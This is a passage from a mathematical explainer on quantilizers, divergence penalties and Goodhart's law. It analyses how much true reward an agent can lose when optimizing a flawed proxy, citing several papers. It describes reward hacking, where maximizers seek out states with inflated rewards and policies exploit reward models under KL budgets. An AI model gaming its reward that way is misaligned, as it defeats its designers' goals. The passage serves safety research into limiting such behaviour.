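The agent picks its distribution P, and then an adversary who knows P picks the true reward V that makes the agent do worst, subject to this limit. The adversary never sets V above U, because that would count toward the limit and help the agent. U therefore never underrates an action, and the best distribution is a quantilizer with q chosen by the rule above. Taylor also considered an agent that can do nothing and get a true reward of zero. This agent acts only if the quantilizer's guarantee is positive.

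The adversary knows P but not which action the agent will draw. It can therefore place the error on the action that a deterministic agent always picks, but it can't tell which action to target when the agent spreads its choice over a hundred. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* compares this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is slow on certain inputs unless it shuffles them first. Randomizing the choice of action would achieve nothing if reward errors fell on states at random. In the known cases of reward hacking, though, the states with inflated rewards are the ones that a maximizer seeks out, which would be very unlikely if the errors were random.

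### Errors in both directions

Everything so far assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey worked out what happens without that assumption. Here is the true reward that each kind of agent can guarantee, for q below 1:

| What the proxy can get wrong | Copying | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates without limit, underrates by at most u | E_D[U] − k | E_Q[U] − k/q − u(1 − q)/q | none, if demonstrators never take its action |
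| Overrates by at most b, underrates without limit | E_D[U] − k | E_Q[U] − b | max U − b |
| Both without limit | E_D[U] − k | none | none |

Small hidden benefits, of at most u, matter because they can offset hidden costs in the average that k limits. If the demonstrators' lower-scoring actions have hidden benefits, their higher-scoring actions can have larger hidden costs without raising the average above k. A quantilizer drops the lower-scoring actions, along with their benefits, and keeps the costs. Its loss can reach k/q + u(1 − q)/q, which equals (k + u)/q − u. A possible hidden benefit of u therefore affects the choice of q in the same way as raising k by u. In the example with k = 1, a u of 1 moves the best q from 0.45 to 0.63, and once u reaches 4, the best agent just copies the demonstrators.

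Now suppose that no action can have a hidden cost above b, while hidden benefits have no limit. A factory robot that can at worst ruin one batch of parts might fit this description. An adversary can put the full cost b on every action that the quantilizer takes, and balance the average by adding enormous benefits to the actions it never takes. The quantilizer then loses b. A maximizer also loses at most b and has a higher proxy reward to begin with, so there is no reason to quantilize. With only the thousand ordinary actions, whose scores run from 0 to 10, and k = 1, the guarantees are

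- 7 for maximizing, 6.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 4 for copying, if b = 3;
- 2 for maximizing, 1.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 4 for copying, if b = 8.

Maximizing is the better choice when b is below 6, and copying is better when b is above 6. Carey's Theorem 8 is meant to establish that no agent can guarantee more than the better of the two. As printed, the theorem caps every agent's guarantee at the lower of the two, which can't be right, since copying guarantees 4 in the second case and maximizing only 2. The proof does support the intended version, because it shows that any agent's worst case is at most a weighted average of the two limits, which can't exceed the larger one.

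If neither hidden costs nor hidden benefits have a limit, the result is much harsher: every agent except an exact copy of the demonstrators can lose without limit. Two actions are enough to show this. Suppose that demonstrators choose left half the time and right half the time, and that the agent goes left 51 percent of the time. Give left a hidden cost of 2,000,000 and right a hidden benefit of 2,000,000. The demonstrators' average hidden cost is zero, so the limit k holds however small it is. The agent's expected hidden cost is

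0.51 × 2,000,000 − 0.49 × 2,000,000 = 40,000.

Multiplying both numbers by a thousand raises the loss to 40 million and leaves the demonstrators' average at zero. The same construction works against any agent that isn't an exact copy of the demonstrators, because such an agent takes some action more often than they do and another less often.

Taylor's 2016 assumption avoids this result because it limits the average size of the errors, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. In the two-action case the average size is 2,000,000, so k must be at least 2,000,000, and the resulting limit of at least 2,000,000/q is too large to be reassuring. For a real task, it therefore matters whether demonstrators are safe because their actions have small side effects or only because large side effects happen to cancel.

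Taylor worried that it might be the latter. Someone who leaves for work a minute late changes which cars meet at every junction on the way, and the consequences over decades may be enormous, for better or worse. People can't foresee these consequences, so the good and the bad roughly cancel. A very capable agent might foresee them, and a quantilizer could then keep most of the expected harm of ordinary behaviour without keeping the benefit. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement of her paper that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

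How much this matters depends on the proxy. If the ranking by U is unrelated to the distant side effects, the good and bad ones will cancel among the top tenth of actions just as they do among all actions. The worst case arises only if U tends to rank actions with bad side effects highly. Carey nonetheless thinks unlimited errors in both directions are the right model for a fully general autonomous system, which would leave imitation as the only safe option. He considers the question open for narrower tasks. A quantilizer would be useful there if it is enough to do somewhat better than a person, if the designers put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations, and if the system doesn't make unseen large benefits rarer.

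### Disasters and successes in the base distribution

Even when the assumptions hold, a quantilizer can make a disaster up to 1/q times as likely. If one human plan in a million ends in disaster, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause a disaster in one out of 100,000 decisions, and a 0.001-quantilizer in one out of 1,000. These rates are the worst case, in which every disastrous plan is in the top fraction q by score. The quantilizer never picks disastrous plans that score lower.

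The same arithmetic limits success. If demonstrators solve a problem with probability s, a quantilizer solves it with probability at most s/q. For an even chance of solving a problem that demonstrators solve one time in a billion, q must be two billionths or less. A disaster that demonstrators cause one time in a billion could then happen half the time. The worst-case framework can't avoid this, because the same cap applies to unusual successes and unusual disasters.

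Taylor proposed a partial answer, targeted-impact quantilization. The designer names a restricted domain in which the agent must have little impact, and leaves the agent free to be far more effective elsewhere. This helps if the designer knows which domain the disasters would come from.

A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from the base distribution D, so a careless choice of D can remove it. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system for curing cancer that could reduce cancer deaths by spreading another fatal illness. A quantilizer avoids this plan only to the extent that D makes it rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) contains a theorem about quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. If one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, a quantilizer is at least as likely to end up in the larger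 set under most ways of assigning utilities to the outcomes. An agent with more resources can usually reach more outcomes, so the theorem bears on power-seeking. It doesn't cover a base distribution taken from people who rarely try to seize resources.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an agent with many actions, only one of which leads to an honest state, with a reward slightly below 1. All the others lead to one corrupt state, where the agent observes a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that picks randomly among high-scoring actions will nearly always reach the corrupt state, because most of them lead there. If it instead picks randomly between the two high-scoring states, it reaches the honest state half the time.

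### Finding the top actions

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had replied to Taylor's first post that there seemed to be no tractable way to compute one. A designer also couldn't train one in the usual way, because the designer can't measure the hidden cost.

Taylor answered that sampling works if q isn't too small. The system can draw a large batch of actions from D, score them all, and pick one at random from the top fraction q. (Best-of-n sampling is similar, but keeps the single best action in the batch.) The batch has to contain many times 1/q actions to approximate the top fraction well, which is practical for q = 0.1 but not for q = 10⁻⁹. Christiano was thinking of small values of q, for which a system would have to search for good actions instead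 of relying on random samples from D.

He proposed protecting only against costs that a machine-learning model can learn to recognize. One network searches for a cost function under which the agent does much worse than the base distribution, the agent learns to behave so that the network can't find one, and gradient descent trains both together. Taylor suggested a similar game in which a second system bets, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the agent or from D. It can profit only from actions whose probability ratio is above the odds, so an agent that keeps it from profiting respects the cap.

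Either version looks much more practical to build, but its guarantee is weaker. If the second network can't tell a disastrous action from an ordinary one, training doesn't limit how often the agent takes the disastrous one. In a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of making AI systems risk-averse still called training a quantilizer an open problem, but people have already built approximations for modest values of q. Carey mentions that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the idea in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world, with the model's predicted performance as the proxy reward.

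### Where to cut the ranking

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, looked at how quantilizers fail when the designer sets the cutoff in the ranking too low or too high. If it is too low, the agent chooses from so many mediocre actions that it achieves little. If it is too high, only the actions with inflated scores remain. Sometimes every high-scoring action does serious harm that the score doesn't reflect, so no cutoff helps and the designer needs a better proxy.

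His suggested remedy was to arrange the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan certainly exists. For example, a designer could ask for a single paperclip, cap the reward at one paperclip, and leave simple wire-bending equipment within the system's reach. If one safe plan gets the maximum reward, many small variations of it probably do too, and they would make up much of the selection. This seems sensible for tasks people already know how to do, but it helps little with the tasks for which they would most want a more capable system.

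Jeremy Gillen has argued that a quantilizer should sometimes also exclude the highest-ranked actions. In the example, an agent could skip the top thousandth of the base distribution and draw from the next tenth. It would never take the flawed action, so its hidden cost would be zero, and its average proxy reward would still be about 9.5.

Under Taylor's assumptions, the extra cut gains nothing. An adversary who knows the rule can move the whole error budget to one of the remaining actions, which makes the expected hidden cost 10 again. Gillen's argument depends on a different assumption, that the proxy quickly becomes less accurate as scores rise. The highest scores are then the least trustworthy, so skipping them is worth the lost reward. He is also unsure that the worst case is the right thing to guard against, since always taking an action at the 99th percentile seems intuitively fine.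 A designer who knew how the errors were distributed could choose the single best percentile and wouldn't need randomness, but small mistakes about that distribution can greatly change which percentile is best.

### Accepting anything above a score

MIRI's announcement presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. The more obvious version accepts any action that reaches a fixed score T. Unlike fixing a fraction, fixing a score does not cap the ratio, even though the two rules look almost the same.

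In the example, about a tenth of the base distribution D scores 9 or more, so an agent that draws from D among those actions is a 0.1-quantilizer. With T = 50, only the flawed action qualifies, and the agent always takes it, a million times as often as D does. In general, a threshold multiplies the probability of each qualifying action by one over the share of D that reaches the threshold, and the designer may not know that share in advance. Armstrong considered a related rule that draws from the actions scoring within some percentage of the maximum. He expected it to select too few mediocre actions and too many harmful ones, compared with a quantilizer. In the example, a margin of 10 percent requires a score of at least 90, and again only the flawed action qualifies.

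An agent that takes the first acceptable action it finds, instead of drawing one at random, could also arrive at the same rare action every time, even when T is low. MIRI's announcement gives the example of building a maximizer and handing it the decision, which is a very effective way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer can do this at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators would, so the protection again depends on how rare such plans are under D.

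*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* actually uses a threshold in its definition of a quantilizing agent, and its bound makes the dependence explicit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in any state it likes. At most m of the N states are corrupt. The agent picks uniformly among the n states whose observed reward is at least T, and stays there. In the worst case all the corrupt states are among those n and are worth nothing, so its expected true reward at each step is at least

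T × (1 − m/n).

If n is no larger than m, this guarantees nothing. The paper therefore also assumes that high rewards are common, with at least a fraction 1 − T of all states reaching the threshold. The best threshold is then 1 − √(m/N). When one state in a thousand is corrupt, that is about 0.97, and the agent is guaranteed a true reward of about 0.94. The assumption keeps the agent from choosing among too few states, as a fixed q does for actions in Taylor's version.

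### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

A more recent family of designs does not aim for high scores. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe agents that try to bring the expected total of one or more measures into a range the user has chosen, called an aspiration. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, an introduction to this line of work, explains that a quantilizer still ranks actions by a proxy utility function, whereas the project's researchers wanted to avoid utility functions altogether.

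Meeting a target in expectation doesn't by itself limit the probability ratio. Suppose an agent in the example aims for an average proxy reward of exactly 8. It could take the flawed action 8 percent of the time and an ordinary action that scores 0 the rest of the time. The average would be 8, but the probability ratio for the flawed action and the expected hidden cost would both be 80,000.

Whether an aspiration-based agent does something like this depends on how it chooses its candidate actions. With a single measure, the algorithm of Dima and colleagues picks one candidate freely from all the actions and, if its score misses the target, mixes in a second candidate from the other side of the target. They leave open how to pick the candidates, but observe, by analogy with quantilizers, that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to pick one that is harmful in some special way.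 They also suggest optional safety criteria, such as avoiding states from which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable, or staying close to a default policy learned from people, as measured by KL divergence.

A designer could cap the ratio by drawing every candidate from D. An action a above the target could then be chosen only as the free candidate, with probability D(a), or as the balancing one, with probability D(a) divided by the share of the base distribution above the target. In the example, a fifth of the base distribution scores 8 or more, so the ratio is at most 1 + 5 = 6. Taylor's optimality result implies that a quantilizer can reach the same average at a lower ratio, and with q = 0.4 it averages 8 at a ratio of 2.5.

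## Proofs that assume something about the reward error

The worst-case proofs assume only that the average reward error under the base distribution is at most k. Under that assumption alone, only a cap on the probability ratio limits the loss. If designers know more, such as how widely the errors vary or how quickly large ones become rare, a looser restriction on the agent is enough. A limit on KL divergence is the loosest restriction in common use and needs the strongest assumption, that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast.

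### Knowing only the average

Suppose a designer keeps the agent's KL divergence from the demonstrators below one nat, and demonstrators take some action one time in a million. If the agent takes that action with probability p and otherwise behaves like the demonstrators, its divergence is

p log(p/10⁻⁶) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)),

which reaches one nat when p is about 0.095. With k = 1, the action can have a hidden cost of a million, so the agent's expected hidden cost can reach 95,000. Rarer actions allow larger losses on the same budget:

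| How often demonstrators take the action | Probability that one nat allows | Possible expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 4.3% | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.45% | 4.5 × 10⁹⁷ |

A tighter budget doesn't change this. A budget of B nats allows action a a probability of roughly B/log(1/D(a)), while its hidden loss can be as large as k/D(a), so for any positive B the possible expected loss grows without limit as the action gets rarer. A budget on the chi-squared divergence gives a smaller expected loss, but still doesn't bound it. With a limit of 1, the one-in-a-million action can cause an expected loss of about 1,000, and the one-in-a-trillion action a loss of about a million.

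The finite ceiling for a KL penalty on a bounded proxy still holds because it comes from the exact formula for the ideal policy. A budget limits only how far the agent moves on average, and policies with the same divergence can have very different largest ratios.

### Knowing how much the errors vary

Write w(a) for the probability ratio P(a)/D(a). Its average under D is 1, and its variance under D is the chi-squared divergence, χ². Let σ be the standard deviation of the hidden cost under D. Then

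E_P[c] − E_D[c] = E_D[(w − 1)(c − E_D[c])] ≤ √χ² × σ.

The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most k + σ√χ².

Hidden benefits are no longer a problem, because the standard deviation counts errors in both directions. In the earlier example, where going left has a hidden cost of 2,000,000 and going right has an equal hidden benefit, an agent that goes left 51 percent of the time has √χ² = 0.02. The bound is 0.02 × 2,000,000 = 40,000, which is exactly what the agent loses.

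For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. If k and σ are both 1 and q is 0.01, the new bound is about 11, while the older bound, k/q, is 100. But a single rare disaster can make σ very large. In the running example of a thousand ordinary actions and one flawed action, σ is about 1,000, so for q = 0.1 the new bound is about 3,000, while k/q is 10. A designer can use whichever bound is lower.

Knowing σ still doesn't make a KL budget safe. An action with a base probability of 10⁻¹² and a hidden loss of a million adds only 1 to the variance. A budget of one nat lets the agent take that action 4.3 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 43,000.

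### Knowing that large errors are exponentially rare

The derivation of the ideal KL-penalized policy showed that E_P[U] − β KL(P‖D) is never more than β log E_D[exp(U/β)]. Nothing in that argument depends on U being a reward. Putting the hidden cost in its place, with s = 1/β, gives

E_P[c] ≤ (KL(P‖D) + log E_D[exp(s c)]) / s for every s > 0.

This is one half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard result in probability. The average of exp(s c) is called an exponential moment. It is finite for some positive s if the probability of a large cost falls at least exponentially with the size of the cost. Such a cost is called light-tailed.

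For a normally distributed hidden cost with average k, the best choice of s gives

E_P[c] ≤ k + σ√(2 KL).

One nat can then add at most 1.4 standard deviations to the expected hidden cost, and ten nats can add at most 4.5. If the exponential moment is infinite for every s, the inequality gives no bound. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give this as the reason the usual KL arguments fail for heavy-tailed rewards.

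Best-of-n sampling shows how much each extra fact helps. With n = 100, the system returns any given output with at most 100 times that output's base probability. A formula Zhang and colleagues use also bounds the chi-squared divergence at about 49 and the KL divergence at about 3.6 nats.

| Known about the hidden cost under D | What to limit | Limit on expected hidden cost | For best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
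| Average k, and no negative costs | Largest ratio R | kR | 100k |
| Average k and standard deviation σ | Chi-squared divergence | k + σ√χ² | k + 7.0σ |
| Average k and a normal distribution | KL divergence | k + σ√(2 KL) | k + 2.7σ |

### Taylor's family of penalties

Taylor also described a family of objectives that connects quantilizers to the KL penalty. In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, the agent maximizes its expected proxy reward minus γ times the Rényi divergence of order α,

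(1/(α − 1)) × log E_D[w(a)^α].

A higher order puts more weight on large ratios. In the limit α → 1, the divergence is KL, and the best policy has P(a) proportional to D(a) exp(U(a)/γ). At α = 2, the divergence is log(1 + χ²). At α = ∞, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the best policy is a quantilizer whose q depends on γ.

Orders below 1 give even less protection than KL. At α = 0 the penalty depends only on which of the demonstrators' actions the agent ever takes. It is zero for an agent that copies the demonstrators one time in a thousand and otherwise takes the top-scoring action, so Taylor treats this end of the family as a plain maximizer.

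Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, tells a designer what each order above 1 requires. With m = α/(α − 1),

E_P[|c|] ≤ (E_D[w^α])^(1/α) × (E_D[|c|^m])^(1/m).

So an order-α budget limits the loss if the designer can limit the average of |c|^m. At α = ∞, m is 1, so the designer only has to limit the average size of the errors. At α = 2 the designer has to limit their average square, and at α = 1.1 the average of their eleventh power. As α approaches 1, m grows to infinity, which is consistent with a KL budget requiring a limit on an exponential moment.

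The shape of the best policy changes with the order as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a budget on the order-α divergence, the best policy has the form

P(a) ∝ D(a) × (U(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

for actions that score above a threshold t, and never takes the rest. (If the budget is large enough, the agent simply draws from the actions with the maximum score.) At high orders the exponent is close to zero, so every action above t gets nearly the same ratio, as in a quantilizer. At orders close to 1 the exponent is very large and the curve approaches an exponential.

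Here is what this does in the running example, when each policy may take the flawed action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators do:

| Order | How the ratio rises with proxy reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | Exponentially | 5.2 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | In a straight line | 5.8 |
| 3 | As a square root | 7.6 |
| ∞ (quantilizer) | Flat above the threshold | 9.5 |

A low order still lets the agent achieve things the demonstrators rarely do. Taylor gives the example of a system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not by the steps a person would take. Its model of how people fill in the grid seldom produces a solution, so a quantilizer that draws from the model seldom does either, unless γ is very low. At a finite order, the agent can make a correct grid far more likely than the model does, and so solve the puzzle. But then little ensures that it solves the puzzle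 the way a person would, which was the reason for imitating people.

Taylor suggested estimating the penalty from a batch of the agent's own actions, which works if the designer can compute P(a) and D(a) for each action. At α = ∞, the estimate is the largest ratio in the batch. A batch of a thousand will usually miss an action the agent takes one time in a million, however large its ratio, so the estimate is least reliable for the rare actions that matter most.

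### Heavy-tailed errors on a tiny KL budget

When large errors aren't exponentially rare, a KL budget can provably fail to limit the average error. Kwa and colleagues call a quantity heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t, multiplied by e^(st), goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive s. They prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed base distribution, any target M and any positive ε, some other distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence from the base below ε.

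The construction takes a high threshold t and multiplies the probability of every value above t by the same factor, until those values have a total probability of b/t. Since they all exceed t, they add about b or more to the average. The divergence is at most about (b/t) × log(1/Pr(value > t)). For a heavy-tailed quantity, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so for any fixed b, however large, the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

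A policy can be much closer to the demonstrators in KL divergence than another policy and still have a far larger average error. Suppose the demonstrators' error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. Their average error is then 2, and errors above any such threshold average twice that threshold. Errors above a million have probability 10⁻¹² under the demonstrators. If the agent moves a probability of 10⁻⁴ onto those errors, its average error rises by 10⁻⁴ × 2,000,000 = 200, to about 202, and its KL divergence from the demonstrators is about 0.0017 nats. If it instead moves a probability of 10⁻⁸ onto errors above 10¹², its average error rises to about 20,000, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0000004 nats. The chi-squared divergence is larger for the second policy, at 100 million compared with 10,000 for the first.

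Theorem 2 proves the converse, that if the base distribution is light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited change in the average, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A policy can reproduce any distribution over whole answers by choosing each token with its probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The divergences at each token add up to the divergence between the whole answers, so they can also be as small as desired.

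Limiting a Rényi divergence of higher order works better here. Zhang and colleagues study errors whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ). This covers normal errors when θ = 2 and includes heavy-tailed ones when θ is below 1. For any order above 1, they prove that the most a policy can raise the average reward grows as the limit on the divergence to the power 1/θ. Best-of-n sampling raises the average reward by at most about (log n)^(1/θ).

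Their theorem concerns the proxy reward, so by itself it rules out runaway scores but gives no guarantee about what people get. The same proof applies to the hidden cost if the cost has the same kind of tails. The limit also doesn't shrink to zero as the policy approaches the base distribution, so it is more useful for showing that the inflation is finite than for predicting its size. Errors that follow a power law, like the 1/t² example, have heavier tails than the theorem allows. In that example, the average of |c|^m is finite only for m below 2, so Hölder's inequality requires an order above 2.

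### A true reward that stalls and one that collapses

In the flawed-action example, a proxy reward of 100 overstates the true reward by a million, so the true reward is very low. An unbounded error is less serious in the setting of Kwa and colleagues, because the proxy reward is also unbounded. An error of a million comes with a proxy reward about a million higher, so the true reward, which is the proxy reward minus the error, can still be ordinary.

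In this outcome, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart", the proxy reward goes to infinity while the true reward ends up no higher than the demonstrators'. The optimization has achieved nothing, which is bad if someone has paid for it or relies on the score, but much less bad than an unbounded loss.

A small KL divergence can even rule out the collapse if the demonstrators' own losses become exponentially rarer as they get larger. This follows from applying the inequality for light-tailed costs to −V instead of c. For example, if the demonstrators' true rewards are normally distributed, a policy within one nat of them loses at most 1.4 standard deviations of true reward on average, whatever the proxy is. If their losses instead exceed t with probability 1/t², the earlier calculation applies to the true reward, and a divergence of 0.0017 nats is enough to raise the average loss from 2 to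 202.

Training may not find the policies in Theorem 1, since the theorem only proves that they exist. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed KL penalty, reward and divergence will more likely both go to infinity, and the true reward may too. They worry more about holding the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting the penalty during training. In their argument, a system can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the expected proxy reward is large, lowering the quality barely reduces it and leaves more of the allowed divergence for more extreme exploits. They therefore expect the true reward to end up near its starting level, though the argument is informal.

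Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed too. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Errors that are light-tailed and independent

If errors are light-tailed and also independent of the true reward, a KL penalty works well. According to Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, the average true reward of the ideal policy then grows without limit as β shrinks to zero, provided the true reward has no maximum. The theorem as stated leaves out independence, but the paper's discussion says it is necessary. The printed proof also seems to assume its conclusion in the last line. With independence, there is a more direct argument:

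exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(c/β).

The two factors separate, so the policy reweights true rewards by exp(V/β), exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. It reweights the errors as well, but this has no effect on the true reward. (The exponential moments must be finite at the chosen β. For normal errors they always are.)

Errors in the reward still waste part of a KL budget. Suppose the true reward and the error are both normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A KL budget of 10 nats then raises the average true reward by 1.4, compared with 4.5 for a perfect proxy, because nine tenths of the divergence comes from selecting for errors.

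The independence assumption is hard to weaken. Assuming only that the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Because the errors vary more than the true reward, almost every very high score comes from that range, so the average true reward at very high scores can't rise past 1. (The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it should be 1, because a high score is still more likely when V is higher within that range.) They believe that real errors depend on the true reward, which could explain why optimization harms language models even though the reward models they measured look light-tailed.

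### Selecting an ever smaller fraction

Heavy tails cause problems for measures other than KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that accepts any action scoring above a threshold. This agent acts as a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises.

Their Theorem 5 assumes independent errors with a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and a true reward with a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted actions returns to the demonstrators' average, because very high scores nearly always come from a very large error on an otherwise ordinary action. Theorem 6 assumes independent errors whose probability falls faster than any exponential as their size grows. The average true reward of the accepted actions then grows without limit if the true reward has no maximum.

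The difference is large even at moderate values of q. Here is the average true reward when V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Fraction selected | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Error exceeds t with probability 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Top hundredth | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top ten-thousandth | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the quantilizer does close to its best when it selects the top fifth. It loses all of that gain if the designer makes q very small, even though none of the actions is disastrous.

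The effect of selecting actions by the proxy depends on how the error's tail compares with the true reward's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out the case where the error and the true reward are independent and both follow power laws. Among the selected actions, the proxy and the true reward become almost perfectly correlated if the error has the thinner tail, but negatively correlated if the error's tail is much thicker. When the true reward is bounded and the error follows a power law, the average true reward first rises with stricter selection and then falls back to its starting value.

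They derive a rough warning for the bounded case that selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward before selection. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting about the top half, and selecting the top 1 percent would need a correlation of 0.99995.

Their illustration is a simulated recommendation system whose users come to want what they have already seen. The measure used to choose among algorithms underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 randomly chosen algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while another of the 100,000 scored 56,539.

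### Errors that grow where the outcome is bad

Selection can also lower the true reward, if the largest errors occur on the worst actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in their Theorem 6, where the true reward is always negative and worse values are exponentially rarer. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is slightly thicker where the true reward is lower. Stricter selection therefore favours worse actions, and as it tightens, the average true reward of the selected actions goes to minus infinity.

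The quantilizer's average reward falls slowly as q shrinks, however. Whatever the errors are, a quantilizer can't do worse on average than drawing from the worst fraction q of the base distribution. The demonstrators in this case average −1. The worst hundredth of their actions average −5.6 and the worst millionth −14.8, so a quantilizer with q equal to one in a million can't average less than −14.8. The construction shows that an unbiased proxy with a fixed variance doesn't make strong selection safe, but the damage at any practical q depends on how bad the demonstrators' worst actions are.

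Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two further cases. When the true reward and the error are jointly normal, and the true reward varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the true reward, whatever the correlation between them. With a threshold of m, the average true reward grows as

m × Cov(V, U) / Var(U).

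The formula remains positive as long as the proxy has any positive correlation with the true reward.

In their other case, the true reward is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error follows a power law overall, but its large values occur mainly where the true reward is close to zero. Selection then drives the true reward down to its minimum. Surprisingly, a thinner-tailed error speeds this up. If the error's density falls as 1/t³, raising the threshold tenfold eventually cuts the average true reward by a factor of 100, or by a factor of 1,000 if the density falls as 1/t⁴. This is a single construction, but it shows that a designer can't predict how much harm selection will do from the thickness of the tail alone.

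### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have in mind. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the base distribution. They require neither light tails nor independence.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the demonstrators' average,

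u = (U − E_D[U])/σ_U and v = (V − E_D[V])/σ_V,

so that E_D[uv] = r. Now take the quantity u − rv, roughly the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Its average under D is zero, and its variance is

1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r².

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument from before, with u − rv in place of the hidden cost, gives

E_P[u] − r E_P[v] ≤ √((1 − r²) χ²).

Rearranging it gives their Theorem 5.1,

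E_P[v] ≥ (E_P[u] − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

The left side is the true gain over the demonstrators, and E_P[u] is the proxy gain. The agent must not do anything the demonstrators never do, because χ² would then be infinite. For tasks with many steps, P and D describe how often each combination of situation and action occurs under each policy.

An agent can maximize the right side by maximizing E_P[U] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_U√(1 − r²). Copying the demonstrators makes the right side zero, so its maximum is at least zero, and an agent that reaches the maximum does at least as well as the demonstrators on average. The penalty weight λ gets smaller as the correlation r gets higher.

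The division by r might suggest that a poor proxy guarantees a larger gain, but it doesn't. The proxy gain is never more than √χ², so the guarantee is at most

√χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r.

The factor after √χ² is about 0.63 when r is 0.9 and 0.27 when r is 0.5. (The paper says in places that the bound decreases as r rises, but its own formula for this ceiling increases with r.)

Suppose the proxy rewards under D are normally distributed. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has a proxy gain of 1.75 standard deviations and √χ² = 3. With r = 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. At q = 0.01, the proxy gain rises to 2.67, but √χ² is nearly 10, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 1.9. If the true reward were jointly normal with the proxy, the actual gain at q = 0.01 would be 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.4. The theorem's guarantee is much lower because it allows for any kind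 of tail.

When proxy rewards are normally distributed, this theorem gives a quantilizer a positive guarantee only if the correlation r is above about 0.6. A policy whose ratio rises linearly with the proxy reward gains more proxy reward for the same chi-squared divergence, and for small changes it can have a positive guarantee at any positive r. Even so, for every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. They argue from their experiments that realistic tasks are often more favorable.

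To use the theorem, a designer needs to know r, which requires knowing the true reward of a representative sample of the demonstrators' actions. Rare disasters make this difficult. In the running example, proxy and true reward agree perfectly on the thousand ordinary actions, but the flawed action's hidden harm is large enough to bring the overall correlation down to about −0.03, so the theorem doesn't apply. If people rated a thousand demonstrations, they would have a 99.9 percent chance of never seeing the flawed action, in which case they would measure a correlation of exactly 1.

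## Proofs about long sequences of decisions

Most of the guarantees cover a single choice, but a working system makes many. Each time a quantilizer acts, it can multiply the hidden harm expected from the demonstrators by up to 1/q, and over a long run these factors can compound. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing the whole sequence as one action restores the 1/q limit, but the agent can then hardly improve on the demonstrators. The solution is to assume that total harm is the sum of the harm from each step, which is reasonable for some tasks and badly wrong for others.

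### One draw or many

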